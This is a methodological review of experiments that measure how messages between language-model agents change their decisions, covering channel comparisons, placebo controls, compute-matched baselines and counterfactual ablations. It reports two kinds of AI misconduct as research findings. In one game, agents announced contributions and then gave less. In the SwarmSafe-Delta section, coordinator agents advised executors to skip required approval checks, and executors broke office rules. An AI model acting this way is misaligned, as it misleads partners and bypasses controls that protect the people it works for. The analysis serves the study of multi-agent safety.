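### From the scenario to deployed systems

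A scenario built to reveal an effect can show that a message can change a decision, but not how often messages do so in practice. Every hidden-profile item combines misleading shared evidence with missing evidence that settles the decision. Agents that work from the same files may rarely face such decisions. To estimate how often they do, someone would have to search records of real work for decisions in which one agent lacked a fact that another had.

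Simplified messages also can't fail in some of the ways real ones do. Chu and Shen's senders chose which facts to send, and a program copied the values, so no sender could misstate a fact or bury it in a long report. Receivers in a deployed system have to cope with both problems.

It is hard to say whether a synthetic result will overstate or understate a real effect. Yadav and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates failures of cooperation, because real agents also face communication costs, limited bandwidth and competing incentives. But real systems may also give agents detailed procedures or reward them for helping. In the same experiments, explicit instructions to share raised o3's output by 83%.

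## Comparing runs with and without communication

If communication could change the agents' decisions in a scenario, the most direct test is a channel comparison. The experimenter runs the scenario many times with communication and many times without it, then compares the decisions. Psychologists used this method on people decades before anyone tried it on language models, and one early experiment included a control that many language-model studies omit.

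### Experiments with people

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, gave people in groups of eight a single choice with real money at stake. Cooperators received 2.50 dollars and defectors received 12 dollars, but for each defection every member of the group, including the defector, paid a fine of 1.50 dollars. Defecting therefore earned a person 8 dollars more than cooperating, whatever the others did. But if all eight defected, each paid 12 dollars in fines and earned nothing.

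Some groups chose without talking, some first talked about an unrelated subject, and some first discussed the dilemma. Some of these discussions ended with a roll call in which each person announced a nonbinding choice. About 30% of people cooperated in the silent groups and after unrelated conversation, compared with about 70% after discussing the dilemma. The roll call made little further difference.

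The unrelated conversation works like a placebo message. It lets people get to know one another and takes up time, so if friendliness or delay had caused the cooperation, unrelated conversation should have produced it too. But relevant discussion still does several things at once. *Social dilemmas*, a review of such experiments, proposes that people cooperate when they have thought the dilemma through and have some reason to believe that others will not defect. Talking about the dilemma helps with both, and the 1977 design cannot separate them. An experimenter with software agents can separate them by having each agent write out its thoughts without showing them to anyone.

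Balliet (2010) pooled experiments of this kind on people in the meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by 0.46. Since language-model agents exchange text, the figure for written messages is the closer comparison, but even that may not apply to them. Pavitt's (2018) review of the human research attributes the effect of talking to group identity, norms of reciprocity and fairness, and trust, and we can't assume that these work the same way in a language model.

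### Running the comparison

Each run starts with fresh agents and ends when their task ends. The experimenter assigns the whole run to one condition, either with or without communication. Opening and closing the channel within a run would make the comparison less clear, because a promise made in round three can still affect decisions in round five, after the channel has closed. Giving a channel to only half of a group causes a similar problem, because the other half will react to what the communicating agents do.

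The experimenter, not the agents, must decide which runs have communication. In earlier research on the Stag Hunt, participants who talked about the game tended to reach the best joint outcome. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* points out that some of those studies did not manipulate communication directly. People who understand a game quickly may have more to say about it. In the paper's own experiment, students had to work out the payoffs by playing, and communication increased their cooperation.

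For the same reason, a run assigned to the channel stays in that condition even if its agents never send a message. If the silent runs were dropped, groups that chose to talk would be compared with runs without a channel, which include groups that wouldn't have used one. Runs that crash or end in invalid answers also need a scoring rule, since a channel may cause some of those failures by making prompts longer.

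It helps to prepare a list of starting configurations, each with a particular task, a particular set of models in particular roles, and a particular order of options, and to run every configuration under both conditions. If $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome of configuration $i$ with the channel and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it, the estimated effect over $n$ configurations is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\bigr].$$

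When runs with and without communication use the same tasks, a hard task counts equally in both conditions. Alternating the two conditions over time also helps, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

The prompts for the two conditions should be identical except for the description of the channel. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, silent agents read that the game would last ten rounds, while agents with a channel read nothing about its length. A player who expects ten rounds has more reason to build trust than one who expects a single round, so this difference can affect the result. The decision should also have its own output limit in both conditions, because if a single limit covers everything an agent writes, messages use up room that a silent agent can spend on reasoning.

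Agents trained with a communication channel may do badly when it is switched off simply because they have never acted without it. Training separate agents without a channel avoids this problem, but the comparison then also includes the channel's effects on what the agents learned during training.

Comparing runs with and without a communication channel measures the total effect of having the channel. This total includes the effects of every message and reply, of later actions that messages influenced, and of merely knowing that others can talk. Someone deciding whether to build a channel into a system needs this number. The comparison does not show which messages mattered, or whether their content made a difference.

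### Results with language-model agents

The effect is also specific to one kind of channel. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared four conditions in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*: no messages, public messages, private messages to one recipient, and both public and private messages. Five copies of a model played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 20 units of play money per round and chose how much to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players, so each unit returned 0.32 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

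Across six models, average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% when agents could send public messages, with or without private ones. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% and Gemini's from 55.5% to 99.5%, while Qwen's reached only 62% even with both channels. With private messages alone, the average was 70%, and Gemini's rate fell to 31.5%. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages establish norms, while private ones lead to side deals that nobody can enforce.

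The cooperation rate misses part of the effect of communication because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a player who gives one unit scores the same as one who gives 20. Public messages raised the average contribution of Claude's agents from 10 to 20, but their cooperation rate could not rise because Claude had already contributed in every round of a separate baseline experiment.

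That baseline experiment also used groups of identical models with no messages and no manager, so it should repeat the silent condition. Yet Gemini cooperated 96% of the time there, compared with 55.5% in the silent condition of the communication experiment. This roughly 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point fall that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to private messages. Grok's two silent results, 16% and 4.5%, are both far below its 95% with public messages. The average over all six models was also fairly steady, at about 63% in one experiment and 59% in the other. The evidence that public messages raised cooperation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that private messages lowered it.

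The number of games is also small. Seyedin and colleagues report five per setup in their methods section but two to five in an appendix. Five games would contain 500 decisions, so every rate would be a multiple of 0.2%. Gemini's rates of 55.5%, 31.5% and 99.5% are not, so they fit two or four games better, unless some decisions are missing.

Madmoun and Lahlou have reported two different results for what appears to be the same experiment. In the 2025 version of their study, a one-word channel raised cooperation in the four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. In the abstract published in March 2026, cooperation rose from 0% to only 48.3%. The game, channel and baseline are the same in both, as is a 27.4% fall in payoffs from a separate result about training. Neither abstract explains the change. The new figure is about half the old one, and the two percentages match 29 out of 60 and 29 out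 of 30. The researchers may have changed which runs they counted or how they scored them, but the match could be a coincidence.

The earlier version described the Stag Hunt as a pilot, with games of three rounds. El Mir and colleagues later used the same four models and payoffs in five-round games, with a communication channel in every run. With no deceptive player present, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds in one set of 20 games. In two other sets, the figure was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other. In the first set, the share of individual agents hunting stag fell from 98% in round one to 85% in round five, so a three-round game would have given a higher average than a five-round one.

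A pilot like this can show that the software works, that agents understand the rules and that the channel probably has some effect. It gives a much less reliable estimate of the effect's size. Someone who expected a rise to 96.7% might plan only a handful of games, which would be far too few if the true figure were 48.3%. The difference also matters in practice, because at 96.7% the channel nearly solves the coordination problem, while at 48.3% it fails more often than it works. Pilot figures can also remain in use, as when El Mir and colleagues, whose team includes Lahlou, still cited 96.7% in June 2026. It is safer to settle the game length and scoring rule after the pilot, then estimate the effect from new runs alone.

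Buscemi and colleagues found that a change in behavior may have nothing to do with a message's content. They compared eight message conditions across four models and four two-player games, for a total of 26,880 games. The conditions ranged from silence to ordinary English and included randomly generated numbers that neither agent had chosen. When two copies of Mistral Large, instructed to be cooperative, played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 61% of the time with random decimal numbers and 57% with random hexadecimal numbers, compared with at least 85% in the other conditions.

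The agents' actions in one-shot games showed no link to which random numbers they received, so simply seeing meaningless numbers probably disrupted their decisions. If the experiment had compared only silence and this channel, communication would have appeared to have a large effect, even though the agents had communicated nothing.

### Other explanations for a gain

When runs with a communication channel go better, the agents may have benefited from the content of the messages. They may also have had more computation, a second chance to answer, more text to read, a commitment to something they had written, or several answers to pool by voting. Adding intermediate conditions can separate most of these explanations.

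| Condition | What each agent does |
|---|---|
| Single decision | Decides once |
| Silent revision | Decides, then reconsiders with no new input |
| Unsent message | Decides, writes a message that nobody receives, then reconsiders |
| Placebo message | Decides, writes a message, reads one from an unrelated run, then reconsiders |
| Real channel | Decides, writes a message, reads its partner's, then reconsiders |

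Each row adds one component to the row above, so the difference between neighboring rows estimates how much that component contributes. These differences add up to the total gain, but the size of each one can depend on the order of the rows. For example, writing a message might matter only to an agent that also receives one.

#### A second chance to answer

Agents that communicate are usually also asked to reconsider their answers, and reconsidering can improve an answer even without a partner's help. Li and colleagues measured this effect by having agents revise their answers without receiving a message. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

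| Test | First answers | Revised alone | Revised with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 69.33 | 70.28 | 70.89 |
| School science | 93.91 | 93.93 | 94.13 |
| School mathematics | 94.62 | 94.74 | 94.68 |
| Graduate-level science | 54.04 | 54.58 | 56.32 |

On the medical exam, accuracy rose 1.56 points between the first answers and those given after communication, but revision without a message accounts for 0.95 of those points. On school mathematics, agents did slightly better revising without a message than with one. On the two science tests, the message accounted for most of the gain, 1.74 of 2.28 points at graduate level and 0.20 of 0.22 at school level. The revision figures are estimates, because Li and colleagues did not run every revision on questions that all three agents had first answered correctly. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

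The silent condition has to use the same revision instructions as the condition with messages. When Li and colleagues replaced a general request for critical thinking with a step-by-step checking procedure, receivers on the medical exam changed their answers less often, even without a message. When the receiver started out wrong and the sender right, revision without a message corrected 6.9% of answers under the first prompt and 3.4% under the second. If the message were tested under one prompt and silence under the other, the measured effect of communication would include this difference.

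#### More computation

One silent revision still uses less computation than a long debate. *PACE* gives a formula for how many independent answers a single agent could produce for the same number of tokens. Suppose that $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and that, from the second round on, each reads the others' latest messages. A single answer costs $c$ tokens for the prompt and $\ell$ for the reply. The debate makes $KT$ calls of that size, and its agents also read $(T-1)K(K-1)$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives

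$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

With five agents, three rounds and replies as long as the prompt, $k$ is $15 + 40 \times 0.5 = 35$. A fair comparison would give the lone agent 35 attempts. Giving it only five, one per agent in the debate, would not control for most of the debate's extra computation.

The group and the lone agent don't need exactly equal computation budgets, as long as any difference works against the researcher's conclusion. A researcher who claims that communication beat a particular lone-agent method needs to have given that method at least as much computation as the group. Otherwise, the group may have won because of its extra computation. To argue that communication brought no gain, a researcher only needs to find a lone agent that did as well as the group with no more computation.

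*PACE* applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 123 of their comparisons, the multi-agent system beat one direct answer from a single model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the comparison used several answers from the single model instead, so the conclusion depended on the choice of baseline. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched resource, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than the single model. This average does not represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies set out to scrutinize claims about multi-agent systems.

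*PACE* also ran its own comparison on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got about 58% right, using about 14,000 tokens. Voting scored an estimated 1.5 points higher than debate, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points higher to 3.5 points lower. A large benefit from debate is therefore unlikely for this model on this exam, but a small one is possible.

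#### Votes pooled over several agents

Voting can improve a group's answer even if its members never communicate. If five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. The control for this effect is a count of the votes the agents would have cast before reading any message. This control requires no further model calls if the debate begins with independent answers.

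*PACE* reanalyzed results from Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among the five agents was right 71.5% of the time. The debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer came from having five answers, and the discussion lowered accuracy by 3.2 points compared with the vote.

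Discussion can do this by making the agents' errors more alike. If four of the five agents in the yes-or-no example copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In *PACE*'s exam experiment, debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers were unanimously wrong on 2.4%. *The Interaction Tax* reports that teams built from different models also reached a consensus as soon as they read one another's work. On open-ended tasks, the first round of interaction made solutions worse 57% of the time.

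The same study found a large benefit on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Critique from other agents raised the success rate from 0% to between 47% and 73%, depending on the setup. An agent can check a claim that a selection is too heavy by adding up the weights, but it has no such test for an open-ended proposal. Voting would not have helped here, because none of the independent attempts were correct.

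#### Extra text in the prompt

An experiment may need placebo messages as well as runs with no messages, as Buscemi and colleagues' random numbers show. In *PACE*'s exam experiment, the placebo was a reply to a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real message. Agents scored 55.0% when they debated with placebos and 56.7% with real messages, so relevant content added only 1.7 percentage points.

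A placebo message that has no effect is hard to find. An answer to a different question can confuse the receiver, as it did in the hidden-profile task, where it pushed agents away from the decoy. A message that restates the shared evidence is less strange but draws attention to that evidence. Experimenters should therefore keep the silent condition alongside the placebo. If agents do worse with a placebo than in silence, comparing real messages only with the placebo will overstate how much communication helps.

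#### Commitment from having written a message

An agent that has just written "I will cooperate" has that sentence in its prompt when it chooses. To measure whether the agent follows its own words, the experimenter lets it write a message but discards the message before delivery. The experimenter then compares its choice with that of an agent that reconsidered without writing. Before choosing, both agents should see the same notice that no message has arrived.

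In a repeated game, discarding the message causes another problem: the partner may act differently because it received nothing, and the sender will see those actions in the next round. Playing a single round avoids this. A one-way channel also avoids it if the study concerns only the receiver, because the receiver writes no messages that could commit it to an action.

The size of this effect probably varies by model. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed both public and private messages, their software flagged about 20% of Qwen's stated contributions as deceptive because the agent then gave substantially less than it had announced. Even when an agent does what it announced, that doesn't prove commitment, because the agent may have decided what to do before writing the announcement.

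### When the average hides the changes

In Li and colleagues' medical-exam results, large effects nearly cancel out. They ran every pair of agents in both directions, so each disagreement produced one case in which the receiver was wrong and one in which it was right. Their published rates imply the following counts for the 720 revisions on questions that at least one agent initially got wrong.

| First answers | Revisions | Right after revising alone | Right after a message | Change |
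|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 116 | 8 | 93 | +85 |
| Receiver right, sender wrong | 116 | 114 | 49 | −65 |
| Both wrong | 436 | 11 | 2 | −9 |
| Both right | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| All | 720 | 185 | 196 | +11 |

The outcome differed between the two conditions in 161 of the 720 revisions (22%), but an average over all revisions would hide most of this effect, showing a gain of only 1.5 points. The first two rows show swings in opposite directions that are much too large to be chance. Receivers often adopted the sender's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The third row shows a smaller harm from communication. When both agents started out wrong, the receiver rarely corrected its answer after reading the sender's reasoning, while a few receivers did correct theirs alone.

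The near-cancellation depends on how often senders are right. If receivers kept responding at the same rates but the sender was right in 90% of disagreements, as an expert might be, accuracy on those disagreements would rise from 16% without a message to 76% with one. If the sender was right in only 10%, accuracy would fall from 89% to 46%. The average effect of a channel therefore depends on the senders as well as on how receivers respond, and it may be different for another mix of agents.

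Li and colleagues could count gains and losses because each revision with a message had a matching revision without one. Whole runs with no such match reveal only the success rate in each condition. If the rates are $p_1$ with the channel and $p_0$ without it, the share of runs whose outcome would differ between the two conditions can lie anywhere in the range

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{share that differs} \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_0,\; 2 - p_1 - p_0).$$

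If half the runs succeed with communication and half succeed without it, communication might have changed the outcome of no runs or of every run. For the medical exam, the two overall success rates alone would have placed the share of runs whose outcome changed between 1.5% and 53%.

The experimenter can ask every agent in both conditions for a private choice before any communication. The conditions can then be compared separately for agents that started out right and those that started out wrong. Silent agents have to state a choice too, because stating one may make any agent less willing to change its mind.

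Averaging over models can hide effects in the same way. In Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, messages in English made selfish GPT-4o agents more cooperative. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time with English messages and more than 54% with every kind of numerical message. Pooling the two models' results could make English messages appear to have no effect on either model.

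Communication may also change how predictable agents are without changing their average behavior. *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking (2026)* therefore used variability rather than payoff as its main outcome, and found that talking before play made agents' behavior more stable.

In a coordination game, the average rate at which agents choose each action can hide a large effect of communication. If the agents in the four-player Stag Hunt each hunt stag half the time, independently of one another, all four do so together in only about 6% of rounds, and the average payoff is 2.1 points. If messages instead lead them all to make the same choice, stag in half the rounds and hare in the other half, each agent still hunts stag 50% of the time, but the average payoff rises to 6.5. An experimenter who compared only how often each agent hunted stag would find no effect, even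 though communication had tripled the average payoff.

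## Replacing a message while holding everything else fixed

Comparing runs with and without a channel can show whether communication helped or hurt, but not which message was responsible. To test a single message, an experimenter can run a counterfactual ablation: go back to the moment before the receiver read the message, change only that message, and let the receiver decide again.

### The procedure

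1. Run the agents normally and record every prompt, message and action, along with the state of any files and tools.
2. Pick a message by a rule chosen before looking at outcomes, and save the run just before delivery. The saved part is the frozen prefix.
3. Copy the saved run several times and give the receiver a different version of the message in each copy.
4. Let the receiver make its next decision once in each copy, and score every decision by the same rule.
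5. Compare decisions that share a prefix, then average the differences over many prefixes.

If $Y_b(m)$ is the outcome for prefix $b$ with the real message and $Y_b(r)$ the outcome with a replacement, the estimate over $B$ prefixes is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl[\,Y_b(m) - Y_b(r)\,\bigr].$$

This average estimates the direct effect of the message on the next decision.

The change should affect only the receiver's copy of the message. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), trained agents exchanged symbols, and the experimenters gave the receiver either the sender's actual symbol, silence, or the symbol the same sender used at that step of the next episode. They left the sender's memory unchanged. The simpler method of silencing the sender from that step onward would have mixed the effect of one message with the effects of all the later ones.

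The saved run also has to contain everything that can influence the decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, include the position of any random-number generator, which a snapshot can easily omit. They also point out that an edited history can conflict with the state of the surrounding world. Suppose a sender deletes a shared file and then reports the deletion. If the experimenter removes the report, the receiver finds the file missing without explanation, which might never happen in a real run. Comparing runs with and without the report measures the effect of being told about the deletion. To measure the effect of the deletion itself, the experimenter has to branch the run before the file is deleted.

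*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same procedure to search results, deleting one document from a recorded list and replaying the run from that point. It attributes any change in the agent's later behavior to the missing document. This inference is valid only if replaying the run with the full list would have produced the original decision, so a test should also include a replay with nothing deleted.

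### What each replacement isolates

| What the receiver gets | What the difference from the real message estimates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of receiving this message at all |
| A placebo of the same length and format | The effect of relevant content, if the placebo is inert |
| A real message from another case | The effect of content specific to this case |
| A message the receiver wrote itself | What a separate sender adds |
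| The same message with one fact changed | Whether the receiver uses that fact |
| The same words under another name | The effect of the apparent source |
| The same message after the decision | The same effect as sending nothing, which makes it a check on the method |

Changing a fact gives the most persuasive evidence, because the experimenter can predict the new decision. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, one agent knew which of ten entries to look up and another held the table. When the experimenters changed the entry, the first agent's final answer changed to match every time.

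On that study's science questions, accuracy was 80.8% with the right message, 72.6% with no message, and 46.8% with a message from a question with a different answer. Deleting the right message therefore lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while swapping it lowered accuracy by 34.0 points, of which 25.8 were harm done by the wrong message compared with no message.

An experimenter can also vary how much of a message is replaced. *LatBridge* (2026) used messages made of internal vectors and replaced anywhere from none to all of their rows with rows from a similar task. For Llama receivers, replacing every row cut the score from 10.0% to 0.8% on one benchmark and from 21.8% to 6.5% on another.

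Replacing parts of a message can show what the receiver responds to. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which several agents share a passage supporting a wrong answer while another has evidence for the right one. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored 89.7% with the original messages and 90.1% with only their facts and reasoning, but 52.2% with only the suggested answers. The receivers were evidently using the evidence, not just copying the suggested answers. However, facts and reasoning from a mistaken sender also turned right answers into wrong ones.

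In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) tried this on a larger scale. They sorted the text of agents' messages into answers, reasoning, verification, references to other agents and statements that an answer was unchanged. They then masked one category at a time in five kinds of multi-agent system. As a control, they masked random text of the same length. For one of their two models, the random masking changed accuracy by no more than about 1.2, so missing text by itself did that model little harm.

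Their main results are harder to accept. They conclude that removing reasoning and verification significantly lowers performance, but for the same model, masking verification raised average accuracy in all three subject areas. In one system, statements that an answer was unchanged appeared in 0.86% of responses on coding tasks, yet masking them supposedly raised accuracy by 70.42 from a baseline of 34.88%. If that figure means percentage points, accuracy would exceed 100%. If it means a relative change, it is still far too large, because those 66 or so responses could have affected at most about 5% of the tasks. The same check applies to any ablation, since removing something should not change more runs than contained it, apart from random variation.

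### Advice that led agents to break rules

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) provides the clearest ablation of ordinary text messages. Its tasks imitate office work governed by rules, such as making a payment that needs approval. An executor agent chooses one of three scripts: check the requirement and then act, act at once, or do nothing. A program runs the chosen script in two versions of the task that differ in one fact, such as whether the approval exists. Acting at once completes the work in the benign version but breaks the rule in the risky one. The program also scores the results, so no one has to judge a transcript.

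In the main experiment, two specialists and a coordinator worked on the task first, and the coordinator sent the executor a recommendation. Zhu calls these messages optional because the executor could always choose the safe script without help. The 48 task pairs, four models and five repetitions produced 960 frozen prefixes, each tested under three conditions.

| Message delivered | Rule violations, risky version | Work completed, benign version |
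|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The real message raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo (95% interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points compared with silence (18.2 to 22.4). It also greatly increased the work completed. An executor that does nothing breaks no rules, so part of the low violation rate without messages came from inaction. In teams of just a planner and an executor, the violation rate was 31.7% with the real message, 4.7% with the placebo and 0.9% with silence.

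The result reversed when the executor needed the message. In 12 other task pairs, the executor could not check whether the requirement was met unless another agent told it where to look. Over 240 prefixes, it completed the risky version safely 88.7% of the time with the real message, 22.1% with a placebo and 14.6% with no message. With directions to the wrong place, it succeeded once in 240 attempts. Violations fell from 10.0% without the message to none with it. These tasks are a positive control, since Zhu designed them so that the executor would need the message.

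To find the source of the harm, Zhu ran a follow-up on 959 prefixes from the optional tasks and sorted them by what the coordinator had recommended. The following table is derived from the published counts.

| Coordinator's advice | Prefixes | Violations with the real message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 219 | 218 | 21 |
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 |
| Do nothing, or unclear | 27 | 0 | 0 |
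| All | 959 | 218 | 60 |

The executor broke the rule in all but one case when advised to act directly. Advice to check first prevented 39 violations that occurred when neutral text replaced it. Subtracting these from the 197 extra violations after advice to act directly gives the net increase of 158 violations, or 16.5 points.

Zhu planned this analysis after seeing earlier results, and prefixes with bad advice may differ from the others in more than the advice. But in a smaller test on 192 prefixes, replacing the recommendation with one known to be safe lowered the risk, and replacing it with an openly risky one raised it. This supports the idea that the advice itself was responsible.

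The four models differed for a similar reason. Claude Sonnet 5 did not recommend acting directly in any of 240 prefixes, and its real messages caused no more violations than neutral text did. The other three models gave such advice in 60 to 81 prefixes each, and their messages raised violations by 14 to 32 points. Each model advised a copy of itself, so we cannot tell whether Claude's executor would have resisted bad advice. Passing one model's messages to another model's executor would test this.

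Changing only the sender's visible label lowered the violation rate slightly, from 22.7% to 22.2%, although the executor chose a different action in 60 cases. Apparent source can matter far more in other settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model saw identical wrong claims presented either as its own earlier thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The model openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 points more often when they were not presented as its own thoughts. Moving a claim out of a model's own reasoning is probably a much bigger change than relabeling a colleague.

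### Why preventing 95.9% of violations overstates the effect

In the same follow-up, Zhu masked the coordinator's message, and 209 of the 218 original violations (95.9%) disappeared. But masking also introduced violations in 31 cases that originally had none, so the 95.9% does not by itself show that the messages caused almost every violation.

| | Violation when masked | No violation when masked | Total |
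|---|---|---|---|
| Violation with the message | 9 | 209 | 218 |
| No violation with the message | 31 | 710 | 741 |
| Total | 40 | 919 | 959 |

The net change is $209 - 31 = 178$ fewer violations in 959 cases, or 18.6 percentage points. Zhu warns against equating the two figures.

The 95.9% figure covers only cases that started as violations, so they could only improve or stay the same. Suppose an executor ignores its messages and breaks the rule at random in 20% of runs. It would commit about 200 violations in 1,000 runs. If we reran those 200 without the message, about 160 would come out clean, and removing the message would appear to prevent 80% of violations. But if we also reran the other 800, about 160 of them would now be violations, so the total would still be about 200 and the true effect would be zero. Zhu's executors varied much less than this, but rerunning identical prompts still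 changed the chosen action in 14 of 192 cases. Experimenters should therefore also replay the cases that went well.

### Splitting an overall effect into parts

Some agents exchange internal numbers that people can't read. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, a system in which one copy of a model passes its key-value cache to another. The cache stores intermediate results from processing the text so far. Since there is no transcript to interpret, researchers have to test such messages by changing them.

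In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, audited LatentMAS with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. They gave the receiver the sender's message about the current problem, its message about another problem, a message that the receiver had produced itself with similar computation, or no message. Let $U_{\text{cur}}$, $U_{\text{oth}}$, $U_{\text{self}}$ and $U_0$ be the receiver's accuracy in these four conditions. The overall effect of the message is $U_{\text{cur}} - U_0$. Adding and subtracting $U_{\text{oth}}$ gives

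$$U_{\text{cur}} - U_0 = (U_{\text{oth}} - U_0) + (U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{oth}}).$$

The first bracket is the part of the effect that remains when the message concerns the wrong problem. The second is the effect of content about the right one. For the smaller model on school mathematics, the result in percentage points was

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

If accuracy was 90% without a message, for instance, it would fall to 83.83% with another problem's message and come back up to 89% with the right one. Both the fall and the rise were distinguishable from zero, but someone who compared only the right message with no message would see a one-point loss and might think the receiver had ignored the message.

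On competition mathematics, the smaller model gained 15.00 points with the original message and 8.33 with a message about another problem. The larger model gained 10.00 and 8.13 points respectively. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. These estimates are imprecise because they come from one run per model, on 60 problems for the smaller and 40 for the larger.

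The same arithmetic can separate useful content from the value of having another agent:

$$U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{oth}} = (U_{\text{self}} - U_{\text{oth}}) + (U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{self}}).$$

For the smaller model on school mathematics, this becomes $5.17 = 7.17 - 2.00$. The receiver's own message did 2 points better than the sender's, although the interval for that difference includes zero. A message about the right problem helped, but there was no sign that it had to come from a separate agent. For the larger model on competition mathematics, however, the sender's message did 10.00 points better than the receiver's own (2.50 to 20.00).

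Both equations hold for any numbers, so we cannot use them to judge whether the replacement was a good one. If another problem's message misleads the receiver and lowers its score by 5 points, the first part of the overall effect falls by 5 and the content part rises by 5. The +5.17 may therefore partly measure the harm of reading about the wrong problem.

A larger audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), found smaller effects using five runs of 500 problems per condition. On school mathematics, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 90.76% with the right message and 89.24% with a message from another problem, a difference of 1.52 points. The larger model scored 93.68% with either message. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, the data ruled out an effect of message content larger than 2.8 points, which is the average gain over text messages reported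 for LatentMAS. The two audits used different settings, but the larger one is better evidence of the effect's size.

The receiver could often solve these problems alone. When Cheng and colleagues instead gave the sender a list of made-up names and code words that the receiver couldn't see, the larger model answered every question correctly with the right message and about 11% correctly with a message based on a different list. So the channel could carry content, and the receiver used it when it had no other way to answer.

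Experimenters can also remove or replace one part of the channel. LatentMAS multiplies each internal vector by a matrix meant to make it suitable as input. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* replaced that matrix with one that leaves the vectors unchanged and found no significant drop in performance on any of three benchmarks. Removing the transfer between agents altogether gave similar or better results on mathematics and science, but worse results on writing code.

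*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the matrix might look harmless in one model but not in another. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the matrix was almost an identity matrix, so removing it barely changed average accuracy over seven benchmarks (72.92% to 73.69%). The larger model represents its input and output words differently, and the matrix converted poorly between the two representations. Removing it raised accuracy from 64.20% to 81.47%. Deleting only whole messages would have shown that they did harm, but not that a faulty conversion caused most of it.

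### Why not read the transcript or compare whole runs?

If a model could read a transcript and predict what would have happened without a given contribution, it would save most of the compute needed to replay the run. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested this kind of prediction on PlanCraft, a planning task based on Minecraft. They asked language models to predict how a team would do without certain agents, then removed those agents and ran the team. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the models expected success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Predicting the effect of one message may be easier than predicting the effect of a missing agent, but checking this would require running the ablations.

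Whole-run comparisons are real interventions, but they often change several things at once. On school mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3 model scored 87.79% alone and 90.07% in LatentMAS. The extra prompts, rather than communication, explain the whole gain, because the model scored 90.67% with the other agents' prompts but none of their internal messages.

Zhu also compared the four-agent team with a single agent that had four passes at the task. The single agent completed 93.2% of the benign versions, compared with 96.5% for the team, and broke rules in only 0.7% of the risky ones, compared with 21.4%. But the single agent had different information and no coordinator to give it bad advice, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. The frozen-prefix ablations do trace the team's violations to its messages, so they are a better way to test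 whether communication caused the violations.

### Can any replacement be neutral?

Deleting a message or blanking it out can disturb the receiver for reasons unrelated to what the message said. On medical exam questions, Cheng and colleagues found that filling the cache with zeros lowered the larger Qwen3 model's score by 14.7 points, while substituting the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. An experimenter who tested only the blank version would have attributed nearly 15 points to content that made no detectable difference.

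A blank that is harmful in one setting can also be harmless in another. When Yang and colleagues inserted zero vectors at a different point in the same system, both models did about as well as with no vectors. Random numbers of the usual size reduced the smaller model's average accuracy to 43.18% but left the larger one at 81.43%, well above the 64.20% it achieved with real messages.

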